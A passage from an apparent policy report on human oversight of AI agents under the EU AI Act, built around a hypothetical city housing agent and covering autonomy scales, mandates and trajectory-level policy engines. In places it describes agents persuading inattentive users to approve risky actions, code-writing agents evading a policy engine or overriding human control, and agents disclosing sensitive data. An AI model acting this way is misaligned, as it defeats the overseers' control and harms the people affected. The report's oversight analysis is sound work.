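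Requirements about directing the system depend much less on outputs. The duties to follow instructions and appoint competent overseers apply as easily to an agent as to a tool. The exception is Article 26(4), which requires the deployer to ensure that input data are relevant and sufficiently representative, to the extent that it controls them. A city controls the application form but has much less control over what the agent finds when it searches registers and writes to landlords. The duty therefore covers less of the input as the agent gathers more of its own material.

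The ability to intervene or stop the system, in point (e), suits agents better than it suits the tools the legislators supposedly had in mind. An agent needs a stop button because it keeps working, whereas a program that returns a score and then waits hardly needs one. Whether stopping an agent helps depends on how much it has already done.

The power of reversal in point (d) depends most on the system producing discrete outputs. An overseer can disregard a recommendation, but once an agent has acted, she can only override or reverse the action, where the action allows it. Point (d) also covers deciding not to use the system "in any particular situation". An agent in constant use presents no such situations unless the provider builds in a way to take a single file away from it.

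The requirement that someone be accountable for the system relies mainly on logs and assigned roles, which can cover steps as well as results. By contrast, the two-person check on biometric matches in Article 14(5) treats the system purely as a tool, because no action may follow a match until two people have checked it.

Other official guidance follows the same pattern. The European Data Protection Supervisor, or EDPS (2025), the EU body that supervises how EU institutions use personal data, says real-time oversight may be the most consequential kind, because an operator can still intervene before the system's output takes effect. But the housing agent may email a landlord, revealing that his tenant is in arrears, days before it produces the decision an operator would review. Nannini and colleagues find the same assumption in ISO/IEC DIS 42105, a draft international guide to human oversight.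 They write that its scope assumes a bounded system that presents discrete outputs to a human reviewer.

None of this puts agents outside Article 14(4). A provider could treat every external action as an output, not only the final decision. If the housing agent takes thirty such actions per file, its overseers must be able to interpret and reverse 60,000 outputs a day instead of 2,000. If the provider counts only final decisions, the number is more manageable, but the requirements on interpreting and reversing outputs would not cover the email to the landlord. The Act does not specify which count is right, and the choice determines how much of the agent's work its overseers must be equipped to correct.

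### The oversight standard and the Commission's guidance

Technical standards are supposed to settle such questions. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, are writing them at the Commission's request. Once the Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. Using a standard is voluntary, but this presumption gives providers a reason to do so, and the oversight standard could therefore shape agents more than the wording of Article 14 does.

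Older documents call this standard prEN 18229-1, where "prEN" marks a draft. A December 2025 guideline from Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), still gave its title as "Logging, Transparency and Human Oversight". The drafters have since divided it. In March 2026 the Serbian standards institute, ISS (2026), registered a separate Part 3 on transparency and human oversight, and by May the draft of Part 1, CEN and CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), covered only logging. Part 3 now covers only human oversight. It appeared in Germany on 7 August 2026 as DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), with public comment open until 7 October.

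The drafters have partly addressed the critics' concerns. The table of contents published by DIN, the German standards institute, includes headings on reaction time, overload, and the "technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention". It divides oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention triggered by an alert, and continuous monitoring. This is broader than the idea of oversight as an official inspecting each result before it takes effect. No heading mentions agents, although Gardhouse and Oueslati asked in May for standards that address them explicitly, with oversight among the priorities.

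Article 14's force over fast agents will depend largely on what a provider must do once it has established that nobody can intervene in time. The article would constrain these agents if the provider had to redesign the system or keep it away from decisions that cannot wait. If a written justification were enough, providers could use the infeasibility of oversight as an excuse, most easily for the agents that are hardest to oversee.

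Agent builders may have to use the first edition for a while. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted an exceptional fast track for delayed AI standards, which lets a draft that passes its public enquiry skip the formal vote. Comments made during the enquiry go into the next version. The decision came before Part 3 was a separate document, so it does not establish that Part 3 will use the fast track. The organisations have finished at least one standard in the series, the one on quality management, which they adopted on 12 July 2026 according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* (2026).

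Even a finished oversight standard may be less specific than a city would like. Gardhouse and colleagues observe that the committee's members come largely from industry, and that the planned accuracy standard contains metrics and methods but no minimum accuracy a system must reach before it can be sold. An oversight standard written the same way would explain how to design a review of past decisions, but not set how many decisions must be reviewed.

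The Commission's guidance deals with agents mainly where they interact with the public. The European Commission (2026) guidelines on transparency, issued in July 2026, name AI agents alongside chatbots among the systems they should make more transparent. These guidelines concern disclosure under Article 50, so they can help a tenant learn that she is writing to a machine, but they do not tell the city how to oversee it. *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, reposted by the European Office of Cyprus, lists guidelines on the high-risk requirements among those the Commission planned for 2026. Two clarifications there would help the housing office more than a new definition of agents: whether an intermediate action counts as an output under Article 14(4), and how precisely a provider's instructions must describe the oversight it expects from the deployer.

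## The case for limiting how much autonomy agents get

Better standards and guidance help only if people can oversee the agent. Some researchers think that people cannot oversee agents above a certain degree of autonomy, and that developers should therefore not give agents that much. The strictest proposal is a ban on fully autonomous agents. Milder proposals attach conditions to autonomy or reserve particular decisions for a person.

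### From rising risk to a ban

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue for the ban in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*. The four researchers, from the AI company Hugging Face, grade systems by how much the AI model, rather than code fixed by the developers, determines what a program does. The housing examples below are this report's additions to their scale.

| Level | What the model determines | What people still determine | In the housing office |
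|---|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about the program's course | Everything | It summarises an application for a caseworker |
| Router | Which of two or more paths the program takes | How each function works | It sends complete and incomplete applications to different queues |
| Tool call | How the program carries out a function | Which functions it carries out | It chooses which register to search, and for what name |
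| Multi-step agent | Which functions to use, when and how, and whether to continue | Which functions exist | It works through a file until it reaches a decision |
| Fully autonomous agent | New code, which it writes and runs | Nothing | It writes a program to search a register that nobody connected it to |

They then assess 14 values drawn from product marketing, industry surveys, case studies and news coverage of agents. For nine of them (accuracy, consistency, flexibility, humanlikeness, privacy, safety, security, trust and truthfulness), they judge that risk increases with autonomy. For the other five (assistiveness, efficiency, equity, relevance and sustainability), they expect greater autonomy to bring both benefits and risks.

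An agent's errors can spread when it carries out several steps of a task. If a model misreads a pay slip while summarising an application, the caseworker may notice. A multi-step agent that makes the same mistake carries the wrong income into the eligibility check, the decision and the letter. There is also a safety risk, because steps that seem harmless individually can combine to cause harm.

The case for a ban at the top of the scale depends on a sharp break between the last two levels, because rising risk alone could equally justify stopping one level lower or adding safeguards at each level. Mitchell and colleagues describe this break most clearly under security. Up to the level of the multi-step agent, developers control the code the agent can reach, so they can, for example, block it from contacting outsiders. An agent that writes and runs its own code can create breaches they did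 not foresee, and with complete freedom to do so, it could override human control. Mitchell and colleagues find "no clear benefit" in full autonomy to offset this risk, and they think semi-autonomous systems offer a better balance of benefit and risk.

The break is a good reason for caution, but the assessment around it rests on reasoned judgements, with no count of incidents at each level. The claim of no clear benefit also fits poorly with the assessment's own entries. The sustainability entry, for instance, says that more autonomous agents may find solutions people would not have foreseen. The best defence offered is that semi-autonomous agents can already deliver most of the benefits, but the assessment does not show this.

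Mitchell and colleagues close with a nuclear false alarm from 1980. By their account, computers wrongly reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America, and people discovered the error by comparing different warning systems. The incident is a strong argument for having a person check before any irreversible action, but a weaker one for banning agents that write code, because the warning computers did not write code.

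Mitchell and colleagues also respond to people who want fully autonomous systems. They argue that humans should keep some control over artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people across most kinds of thinking) if anyone develops it, even though some researchers expect it to be fully autonomous by nature. Their position depends on developers being able to make a system highly capable without also making it highly autonomous.

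### Autonomy as a design choice

Scales for grading AI systems differ on whether they separate autonomy from capability. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such scales, Morris and colleagues suggested in 2023 that systems reach higher levels of autonomy as their capabilities progress. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) instead treats autonomy as a decision developers make. It defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement, and grades it by the role left to the user.

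In the example used to make this point, the model, its tools, its working environment and the user's request stay the same, and only the user's role changes. The user asks for help understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy since 2022.

- As an operator, the user plans the research and the agent helps on demand, for example by suggesting search terms.
- As a collaborator, the user divides the work with the agent and can take over its share at any time.
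- As a consultant, the user gives feedback and preferences while the agent leads. The user can ask for changes but may have no way to take over.
- As an approver, the user hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants a consequential action signed off.
- As an observer, the user can read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch, but cannot otherwise influence the work.

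These are sketches rather than experiments with users, but they show that a capable model can work in any of the five arrangements. A software company therefore can't justify an unsupervised housing agent by saying its model is too advanced to wait for people.

Such scales are much older than AI agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for companies that build their own agents, adopts the five roles and traces the idea to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for controlling undersea vehicles remotely. The best-known descendant is the set of levels for self-driving cars, which regulators and industry use.

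Feng and colleagues also distinguish autonomy from agency, which they define as an agent's capacity to form an intention and carry it out. An agent's tools limit that capacity. A program that can only use a calculator has little agency, even if it runs all day without supervision. The city can therefore reduce the autonomy of the housing office's agent by requiring a caseworker's approval before it refuses anyone, or reduce its agency by removing the function that issues refusals.

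Feng and colleagues accept that the risks of the observer arrangement may outweigh its benefits in most cases, but they do not call for a ban. They see two situations that might justify it: a closed environment, where the agent's actions cannot affect the outside world, and work so complex that people would introduce errors by intervening. A housing office is not a closed environment, and a city would need good evidence before it argued that its caseworkers made decisions worse by intervening.

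### What the Commission's advisers ask for

*The next phase of artificial intelligence*, an Ethics Advice Mechanism statement dated 16 November 2026, argues that traditional guard rails no longer suffice. Two bodies that advise the European Commission, the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies and the Group of Chief Scientific Advisors, issued it jointly. They accept faster progress for lower-risk applications but want tougher tests, closer human oversight and safeguards that work for "high-risk, highly autonomous or difficult-to-reverse deployments".

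The word "or" makes this advice broader than the AI Act. Under Article 14, a system's autonomy affects how much oversight it needs only if the system is high-risk. The advisers treat high autonomy as sufficient reason for stronger safeguards, so their advice would also cover a general office agent outside the Act's high-risk list. But the abstract does not define "highly autonomous", and a regulator would need a scale like the ones above to apply the term.

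The advice stops short of a ban because a developer could meet every demand in it. DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026), a commentary by a US non-profit, lists the four recommendations: keep the rules strong, let AI advance and spread more slowly where it is more dangerous, become able to evaluate models without relying on their makers, and set up lasting arrangements for safety and for learning from experience. The abstract also calls safety and security "absolute prerequisites" for development and deployment. A regulator could use that phrase to hold back an agent that failed its tests, but an agent that passed could go ahead. Mitchell and colleagues' proposal would rule out a fully autonomous agent whatever its test results.

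Supporters of firmer limits worry that conditions may come too late. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* warns that AI systems are gaining autonomy even though some have already behaved deceptively. It adds that many experts expect meaningful human control to become increasingly difficult in the coming years. If that is right, limits are easier to set now than after cities and companies depend on agents. The advisers share some of this concern, describing individuals, organisations and societies as increasingly dependent on AI.

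### Where the line falls for the housing agent

The housing agent is a multi-step agent on Mitchell and colleagues' scale, because the software company decides which functions exist and the agent decides which to use, when and how. Their ban would not apply to it, even if it refused families emergency accommodation all day without human supervision.

A small change to the agent could make it unclear whether the ban covers it. Suppose it writes a short program to add up a tenant's irregular wages and runs it in a sealed environment. The agent would fit the top level in Mitchell and colleagues' table, a model that creates and executes new code, but not their introduction's description of systems that write and run code "beyond predefined constraints". The introduction's version is more sensible, because coding agents routinely write and run programs within set limits, and banning them all would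 have little to do with danger to people. It also fits the statement in *Defining AI Agents* that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. A ban on agents that nothing reliably confines is easier to accept, but it would apply to almost nothing a city might buy.

UNESCO's rule of final human determination reserves irreversible, hard-to-reverse and life-and-death decisions for a person. This gives a firmer basis for limiting agents' autonomy in public services, and it fits the nuclear example better than a test based on code. In Feng and colleagues' terms, the person cannot merely be an observer of such decisions, and can be an approver only if they really decide. The Commission's advisers also single out deployments that are difficult to reverse, but they ask for stronger safeguards rather than a human decision.

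A limit on decisions can also apply to very simple software. A router that sends every application with a missing document straight to refusal is near the bottom of Mitchell and colleagues' scale. But if one of those applications comes from a family facing eviction that day, the router has made a decision that UNESCO reserves for a person, and the effect on the family is the same however simple the program is.

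The city could therefore set the agent's autonomy separately for each kind of decision. The agent might award small rent supplements while caseworkers observe, ask for approval before making large payments, and do no more than prepare the file when someone applies for emergency accommodation. Even a grant can be hard to reverse, because the household may have spent the money by the time the city finds a mistake and tries to reclaim it.

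### What is lost if every consequential step waits

Baum, Kiener and colleagues object in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) that continuous review defeats the purpose of using an agent. In their example, an agent handles a research leader's correspondence at a rate of dozens of items an hour. If she reviewed each action properly as it happened, she would have to approve decisions one by one and would lose the time she had hoped to save.

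The approval workload would be worse for the housing office. At thirty external actions per file, the agent would request approval 60,000 times a day. At one minute per request, reviewing them would take 1,000 hours, which is a full working day for 125 people and twice the time needed to check every file by hand.

Applicants would lose as well, because a routine email to a landlord might wait over a weekend for approval and the rent support would then arrive late. If a family must leave their flat at five o'clock and nobody has answered the agent's request by then, the delay has the same effect as a refusal. A limit on autonomy therefore needs a rule for what the agent may do when nobody answers. The city could let the agent grant a night's accommodation on its own but leave every refusal to a caseworker.

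Neither Mitchell and colleagues nor UNESCO asks for a person's approval at every step, so the objection does not apply to their proposals. Mitchell and colleagues accept multi-step agents under some human control, and UNESCO's rule covers only the gravest decisions. If 400 of the day's 2,000 decisions refused, reduced or ended assistance, checking each of those for fifteen minutes would take 100 hours, or about thirteen caseworkers. If the city checked only refusals of emergency accommodation, and there were 40 of them, two caseworkers could handle the work. The figures are invented, but they show that the staff time required depends mostly on which decisions the city reserves for human review.

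Some of this staff time also helps people keep their expertise. Feng and colleagues recommend the operator role for high-stakes work that needs expertise, and note that people learn and keep skills by doing part of a task themselves. A caseworker who still decides difficult applications every day is probably better at recognising a bad decision by the agent than one who only monitors it.

### When users switch approvals off

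A required approval limits an agent only if people keep the requirement on and read what they approve. Many coding agents have a setting that lets them work without asking, and a team leader with a backlog would have good reason to want the same for the housing agent. Caseworkers can also make the requirement meaningless by approving everything without reading it.

Feng and colleagues ask how designers can prevent "meaningless rubber stamping", and warn that an agent whose objectives conflict with its user's might gradually persuade an inattentive user to approve risky actions. An agent may also fail to identify an action as consequential, and so never request approval. They compare an agent that can earn money on its own with one that needs a simple approval first, and conclude that the risks are similar. By the same reasoning, a housing agent that needs one click to approve each refusal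 may turn away much the same families as one that needs no approval.

One proposed remedy is an autonomy certificate, which would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. The developer would give an outside body a working copy of the agent and evidence that it stays within that level. A new tool or a different working environment could invalidate the certificate. The proposed test starts by running the agent without a user. If it completes the tasks to the required standard, it counts as fully autonomous. If not, the testers add human involvement until it succeeds.

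Such a test could show which approval steps are easy to switch off. If the testers tried every setting available to the city, an agent with an optional approval step would finish the work alone and receive the highest autonomy level, whatever its manual recommended. The test would still miss careless approval, because it measures how much human involvement an agent needs, not how carefully the person considers each approval.

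The advantage of banning development is that a system that was never built cannot be switched on. But Mitchell and colleagues' ban would not help here, because turning off approvals does not make the housing agent fully autonomous in their sense. It remains a multi-step agent with the same functions and fewer people involved. The in-built constraints in recital 73 of the AI Act are not a complete answer either, because they only have to prevent the system from overriding them, and an impatient manager could still do so.

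Removing a function is more robust than adding an approval step. The software company could build the agent to be unable to refuse emergency accommodation, so a caseworker would have to write and issue each refusal in the city's own case system. She might still copy the agent's notes without thinking, but no setting would let the agent refuse a family by itself. The company would have to change the product to restore that power. That change would require a new certificate under Feng and colleagues' scheme and could count as a substantial modification under the AI Act.

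## The case for overseeing the mandate instead of each action

After removing the agent's power to refuse emergency accommodation, the city still has to control how the agent uses its remaining functions. One view is that people can do this without reviewing each action, by setting the terms on which the agent acts, checking what it did under them, and revising those terms. Baum and colleagues call this anticipatory oversight and want organisations to use it alongside reactive oversight, in which a person responds to what the agent does.

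### Why reviewing actions or totals falls short

Reviewing every action takes up the time the agent was meant to save. The usual alternative is to review overall patterns occasionally. Baum and colleagues consider this too coarse, because a harmful pattern may become visible only after the harm has happened.

In the example of the research leader's correspondence, the agent declines meetings only for good reasons, such as a taken slot or a minor topic. But students tend to ask at short notice, so over a week most of the refusals go to them. The research leader regards supervising students as a central duty and would reject this pattern if she saw it. The agent also sends an unpublished manuscript to half a dozen people, each with a plausible reason to read it, so confidential work circulates far more widely than she would allow.

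If she had reviewed each refusal separately, she might have approved them all. A weekly count of declined meetings might also have looked normal. To notice the problem, she had to have already decided that students take priority over, say, journalists. Both kinds of review depend on such a standard, and someone has to set it before the agent starts if the agent is to follow it.

This is a good argument for setting standards early, but it does not show that periodic review is always too coarse. A weekly breakdown by type of correspondent would have revealed within days that students were being neglected, soon enough to rearrange most meetings. A weekly review would come too late for a family that the housing agent had left without shelter.

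The idea goes back to Thomas Sheridan's work on supervising automated machinery, which divided the supervisor's job into planning the task, teaching it to the machine, monitoring, intervening, and learning from the result. As automation increases, monitoring gets harder without slowing the machine down, and people's attention drifts. Baum and colleagues conclude that more of the supervisor's work has to happen before and after the agent acts.

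Managers already delegate to staff in much this way. But a new caseworker learns the office's unwritten priorities from colleagues, and her manager can ask whether she has understood them. An agent has no such experience, and a conversation may not change how it behaves later. The city therefore has to write down much of what it could leave unsaid with a person.

### Control from a distance

The theory of meaningful human control, which grew out of the debate on autonomous weapons, explains how someone could be in control of individual decisions without seeing any of them. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sets two conditions for such control, tracking and tracing.

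Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant human reasons, so that its behaviour would change if those reasons changed. One image classifier told wolves from huskies by looking for snow in the background. Its answers were good, but it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A housing agent could similarly get most income decisions right by relying on the applicant's address. To check for this, the city would have to change the income on a test file but not the address, and see whether the decision changed.

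Tracing means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. The condition fails when no single person understands both. In the housing office, the software company's engineers might know that the agent misreads irregular wages but consider its use the city's responsibility. The head of housing might accept responsibility for the decisions but believe that the agent reads all wages correctly.

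Neither condition requires a person to be present when the system acts, and the two together don't guarantee good goals. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a commander who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack can be in control of it. By the same reasoning, a city would control an agent that faithfully carried out a policy of turning away as many people as possible. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) sets a stricter standard, under which a system must track normative reasons. These are considerations that really count for or against an action, whether or not they motivate the people in charge.

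Reasons also differ in how close they are to the action. A near (proximal) reason concerns the immediate step, such as wanting to brake now, while a remote (distal) reason is a plan, value or norm behind many steps, such as wanting to get home safely. *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, 2019) applies this distinction to a fatal 2016 crash involving a Tesla on autopilot. The car would have slowed if the driver had pressed the brake, so it responded to his near reasons. But its sensors missed a lorry crossing the road, and it had no way to act on his plan of arriving safely when he failed to take over. A car with that ability could, for example, have slowed down and stopped once he ignored its warnings.

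A caseworker who approves each letter can control the housing agent's immediate reasons for acting. A mandate is meant to give the agent broader reasons, such as keeping families housed and protecting their privacy.

But remote reasons do not always settle a decision. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, points out that the relevant reasons, once weighed, may not favour any single option. When flats are short, for example, stating the city's values will not settle which families get them, so the city must either choose a rule, such as longest wait first, or leave the choice to a person.

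### What a mandate contains and how it changes

Baum and colleagues call a mandate a "normative agenda". Besides goals, limits and conditions for asking a person, it includes considerations that the agent should weigh where the rules leave a choice. Much of the agenda comes from the role of the person delegating. For example, a research leader has duties of confidentiality and supervision before she writes anything down.

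They do not expect the mandate to be complete. One consideration can override another, and a new fact can change which of them applies. The research leader's agent may normally decline requests from journalists, but not when the journalist turns out to be a long-standing collaborator. Since nobody can list every such exception in advance, Baum and colleagues want people to revise the mandate in a repeating cycle:

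1. In the specification phase, the person writes or amends the mandate, perhaps after trying a draft on simulated cases.
2. In the action phase, the agent works within it.
3. In the inspection phase, the person compares the agent's trajectories with the mandate, and people affected by the agent can object.

Inspection often reveals priorities that people hold but never wrote down, as well as cases where the agent had to choose without guidance. The cycle can combine quick checks at the end of each day with a broader review every few months.

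Overseeing the mandate requires software that lets people express reasons and exceptions as well as flat rules. The software must also put revisions into effect promptly and keep records, including justifications, that people can read and compare with the mandate.

Some of this already happens. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers who use agents, describes four kinds of oversight work, one of which is setting instructions and limits beforehand. Some developers spent a lot of time on this, but they had to do it with limited information about the agents. A city that buys its agent from a supplier would probably know even less.

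Revision can also loosen a mandate. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends human decisions at defined points, chosen according to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity, with fewer approvals once an agent has proved reliable. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, describe a public body whose agent sorts incoming documents and emails them to the right department. As the agent became more accurate, the designers stopped requiring an expert to confirm every email and sent the expert only the cases where the classifier's confidence was low. Loosening was fairly safe there because the recipient of a misdirected email could notice the mistake, whereas a family wrongly refused support may not know that a mistake was made.

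### Rules over a whole trajectory

A written mandate gives people little control unless something enforces it. Instructions to the model make bad behaviour less likely but do not prevent it. Ordinary permissions do prevent it, but they don't account for what the agent has already done. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) points out that an agent that may read a database and send emails can leak confidential data. Each action is harmless on its own, so a rule that examines one action at a time will miss the leak.

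Their solution is to judge each proposed step in the light of the steps before it. They define a policy as a function:

π(A, P, s, Σ) → [0, 1]

Here A is the agent's identity and registered details, P is the sequence of steps it has completed, s is its proposed next step, and Σ is a record shared across all the organisation's agents, such as which of them have read which data. The result is the probability that step s would violate the policy. An ordinary permission is a special case that ignores P and Σ, and returns 0 if the type of action is on the agent's list and 1 if it is not.

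The housing office could have a policy that forbids refusing an application for missing documents unless the file records an earlier reminder to the applicant. The same refusal letter would then be allowed in one file and forbidden in another, depending on whether a reminder had been sent. A rule based only on the letter could not distinguish the two cases.

A program called a policy engine checks every proposed step and combines the scores from all n policies:

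v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂) … (1 − πₙ)

If the policies are independent, v is the probability that the step violates at least one of them. Depending on v, the engine allows the step, pauses it (for instance, to ask a person), or blocks it and ends the task. If ten policies each return 0.1, v is about 0.65, so the engine may stop a step even though no single policy returned a high value.

Kaptein and colleagues present no experiments. They acknowledge that nobody has yet calibrated such scores, so a score of 0.7 does not reliably mean a 70 percent chance of a violation. The lack of calibration matters less for yes-or-no rules, which they expect to be the large majority.

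*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) includes a small demonstration of such rules. In four test sequences, every tool call is legitimate on its own but the sequence breaks a rule, for example by issuing a refund before the required check or making a third transfer when the limit is two. The trajectory rules caught all four violations and raised no false alarm on a compliant sequence, while a guard that considered each call separately caught none. The test was built so that the per-call guard had to fail, so the result shows what trajectory rules can express but doesn't measure how often real agents break them.

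Other systems use the same principle. *VIGIL* (2026) extends access rules to the order and history of an agent's actions. *Sapien* (2026) allows a call only if the agent's past calls, followed by the new one, form the start of a permitted sequence. It also lets a language model judge conditions written in ordinary language. Kaptein and colleagues want policies to be deterministic, giving the same result for the same input, so that an auditor can reproduce each decision. A city would have to compromise, because software can count reminders reliably but cannot judge by a fixed rule whether an applicant sounds frightened.

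The engine can prevent violations only if every action passes through it. An agent that can write and run code might find a way around it, and another company's agent may supply only logs afterwards. Kaptein and colleagues also recommend that agents stop whenever the engine fails, at least where regulation requires guarantees. In the housing office, a stopped agent could leave a family waiting for a night's accommodation, so the city would need staff on call.

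### A mandate for the housing agent

The city's mandate might read as follows:

- Purposes: decide every application under the city's rules within ten working days, starting with households that face eviction.
- Boundaries: grant rent supplements of up to €400 a month. Write to landlords to confirm tenancies. Never refuse emergency accommodation. Enter any decision to end assistance as a draft that takes effect after two working days.
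- Considerations: where the rules leave a choice, prefer the outcome that keeps a household in its home. If an applicant does not reply, try another way of reaching them before refusing.
- Conditions for asking a person: the household faces eviction within seven days, the records conflict, or refusals in any street rise by a fifth in a month.

Safin and Balta describe ways to build such terms into the software. A spending cap inside the payment tool is an example of what they call tool fencing. The two-day draft is an example of write staging, which keeps an action reversible until someone or something confirms it. They also distinguish fixed checkpoints from escalation, where the agent decides it needs help. A recorded eviction date can trigger a checkpoint automatically, but a conflict between records may lead to escalation only if the agent notices it.

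Suppose a woman applies for rent support after leaving her violent husband, who owns the flat they shared. The register lists him as her landlord. The agent writes to ask him to confirm when the tenancy ended, and includes her new address so that he can identify the right file. The agent has stayed within the mandate, and none of the conditions for asking a person applies, but once he has read the letter, the disclosure can't be undone.

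A broader consideration, such as "protect the applicant's safety", might have helped if the agent had connected the shared surname, the sudden move and a remark in her application. Baum and colleagues cite 2025 tests by Kilov and colleagues in which language models handled neatly packaged ethical cases well but struggled to separate morally relevant facts from distracting details. Newer models may do better, but the city would still rely on the agent's judgement where a mistake is most dangerous.

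After inspection, the city could add a firmer rule that bars the agent from sending an applicant's new address to anyone unless an earlier step in the same file records her consent. A policy engine can enforce this because it only has to check the trajectory for that step. The rule will protect later applicants, but it comes too late to help this one.

### Who has to answer for a failure

Baum and colleagues distinguish four ways this kind of oversight can fail. Where the failure occurs helps determine who must answer for it.

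| Failure | What goes wrong | Example in the housing office | Who answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | The mandate is incomplete or unsuitable | It has no rule about landlords who endanger applicants | The city |
| Translation | The software does not turn the mandate into a form the agent can follow | A preference for keeping families in their homes becomes a rule without exceptions | The software company |
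| Compliance | The agent does not behave as the mandate requires | It pays €600 despite the €400 limit | The software company |
| Inspection | Nobody properly compares the trajectories with the mandate | Staff skip the monthly review, or the logs are unreadable | The city for a skipped review, the company for unreadable logs |

When harm occurs even though everyone did their job well, Baum and colleagues rely on strict moral answerability, an idea developed by one of them, Kiener. In *AI and Responsibility* (2024), Kiener argues that a person is answerable for a harm if they caused it and had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm, even if they were not at fault. His example, borrowed from Bernard Williams, is a careful lorry driver who runs over a child through bad luck. The driver does not deserve blame, but we would find it callous if he told the parents that the death had nothing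 to do with him. He owes them an account of what happened and of the care he took.

The philosopher David Shoemaker disagrees. He holds that people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement, and that the driver has no faulty judgement to correct. He also argues that people must have had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against what they did, which they lack when nobody could have foreseen the harm. Kiener replies that the opportunity to take precautions beforehand is enough, and Baum and colleagues adopt this reply. Someone who delegates to an agent has that opportunity when writing and revising the mandate.

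In the case of the violent husband, the city probably could not plead bad luck. Housing offices regularly deal with people escaping violence, so a competent one should have foreseen the danger, and the city would be open to blame as well as answerable. If the husband had owned the flat through a company that nobody could have connected with him, the city would still owe the woman an explanation, but it might have a good excuse. If the software had also failed, the company behind it would owe her a full answer too, because on this account one party's responsibility does not reduce another's. Strict answerability does not settle whether anyone must compensate her.

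Baum and colleagues do not extend their account of responsibility to institutions that delegate, as the city does here. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio accept that a company or a state can control a system, which helps with tracking. But tracing still requires a person who understands the agent and accepts responsibility for it. The city would therefore need to name someone, such as the head of housing, and give that person the knowledge and authority to change the mandate.

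### Whether a mandate satisfies Article 14

Article 14 of the AI Act concerns oversight while a system is in use. Baum and colleagues argue that this includes writing the mandate, even though that may seem to happen earlier, because specification, action and inspection form a repeating cycle and so are all part of the system's operation. A caseworker who reads Monday's files and tightens a limit on Tuesday is overseeing a system in use. A council does not provide this kind of oversight if it approves a mandate before launch and never looks at it again.

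They also match their requirements to the abilities listed in Article 14(4). Readable trajectories help people understand and monitor the agent, and a mandate expressed as reasons makes the agent's output easier to interpret. A revisable mandate, tripwires and handovers to a person help people override and stop the agent.

The match is weakest for the power to override the system "in any particular situation", because conditions for asking a person work only in situations that someone foresaw. In the woman's case, nothing would have alerted a caseworker. But Article 14(4) requires only the ability to intervene, so a provider could plausibly comply, but only if caseworkers can open any live file, pause it and reverse what the agent has done. Even with these controls, some actions may be impossible to undo, as Gardhouse and colleagues note, so the mandate has to stop the agent before it takes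 an action like sending the letter to the husband.

Kaptein and colleagues regard pausing for human approval as a direct way to implement Article 14, but say that sending every action to a reviewer would satisfy the letter of the article and defeat its purpose. They think the important choice is when to ask a person and what to show them.

Article 14 binds the software company, but the city writes the mandate. Baum and colleagues suggest that writing the mandate could fall under the deployer's duties in Article 26, and that the company must supply software that can apply a mandate and record how the agent followed it. They leave open whether writing a mandate could amount to a substantial modification, which under Article 25 can turn a deployer into a provider. That would be unfortunate, because a city that wrote a careful mandate could take on more legal duties than one that accepted the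 company's default settings.

Baum and colleagues do not claim that current agents meet their standard. They cite tests by Shapira and colleagues that found eleven kinds of failure, including obeying people who did not own the agent and disclosing sensitive information. If a high-risk agent needs anticipatory oversight and the technology cannot yet support it, they think organisations should postpone using the agent. They do not say that using it anyway would breach Article 14, since that depends on the case.

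### Illusory control and moral luck

A mandate also produces documents, which can make an organisation look in control when it is not. The housing office might have a well-written mandate, a schedule of inspections and a file of signed reviews, while the agent goes on making the same decisions as before. Baum and colleagues call this oversight theatre. They admit that their approach does not prevent it, but argue that it makes the pretence easier to identify, because an outsider can ask whether the mandate contains real reasons and whether anyone compared whole trajectories with it. The city also remains answerable, however complete its paperwork is.

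This reply works only if someone outside the housing office can check the agent. An auditor could test tracking more directly by changing one term of the mandate in a test environment, such as how many times the agent must try to reach an applicant, and seeing whether the agent's behaviour changes. If it does not, the mandate is not controlling the agent.

The other objection concerns moral luck, which arises when people's moral standing depends on events they could not control. Suppose two cities adopt the same mandate, with the same gap, and only one receives an application from a woman whose landlord is her violent husband. That city has to answer for a serious harm, while the other, which was just as careless, never learns of its mistake. Baum and colleagues accept that their approach shifts moral luck without removing it. The luck now lies in whether the mandate happened to cover the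 cases that came up, rather than in whether the agent happened to act well.

They deny that this turns bad luck into fault. The city must answer either way, but it deserves blame only if it can neither justify what it did nor offer a good excuse. This is a reasonable defence against blaming the unlucky city too much, but it does little about the lucky one, where nobody has suffered a harm that would entitle them to an answer. Cities could reduce this difference by sharing their inspection findings, so that one city's failure leads others to correct their mandates before anyone is hurt.

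Inspection takes time, and Baum and colleagues expect oversight to fail in practice if an organisation gives the person responsible neither enough time nor suitable tools. A city that bought its agent to save on staff will be tempted to cut inspection.

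## Whether people can follow long-running agents

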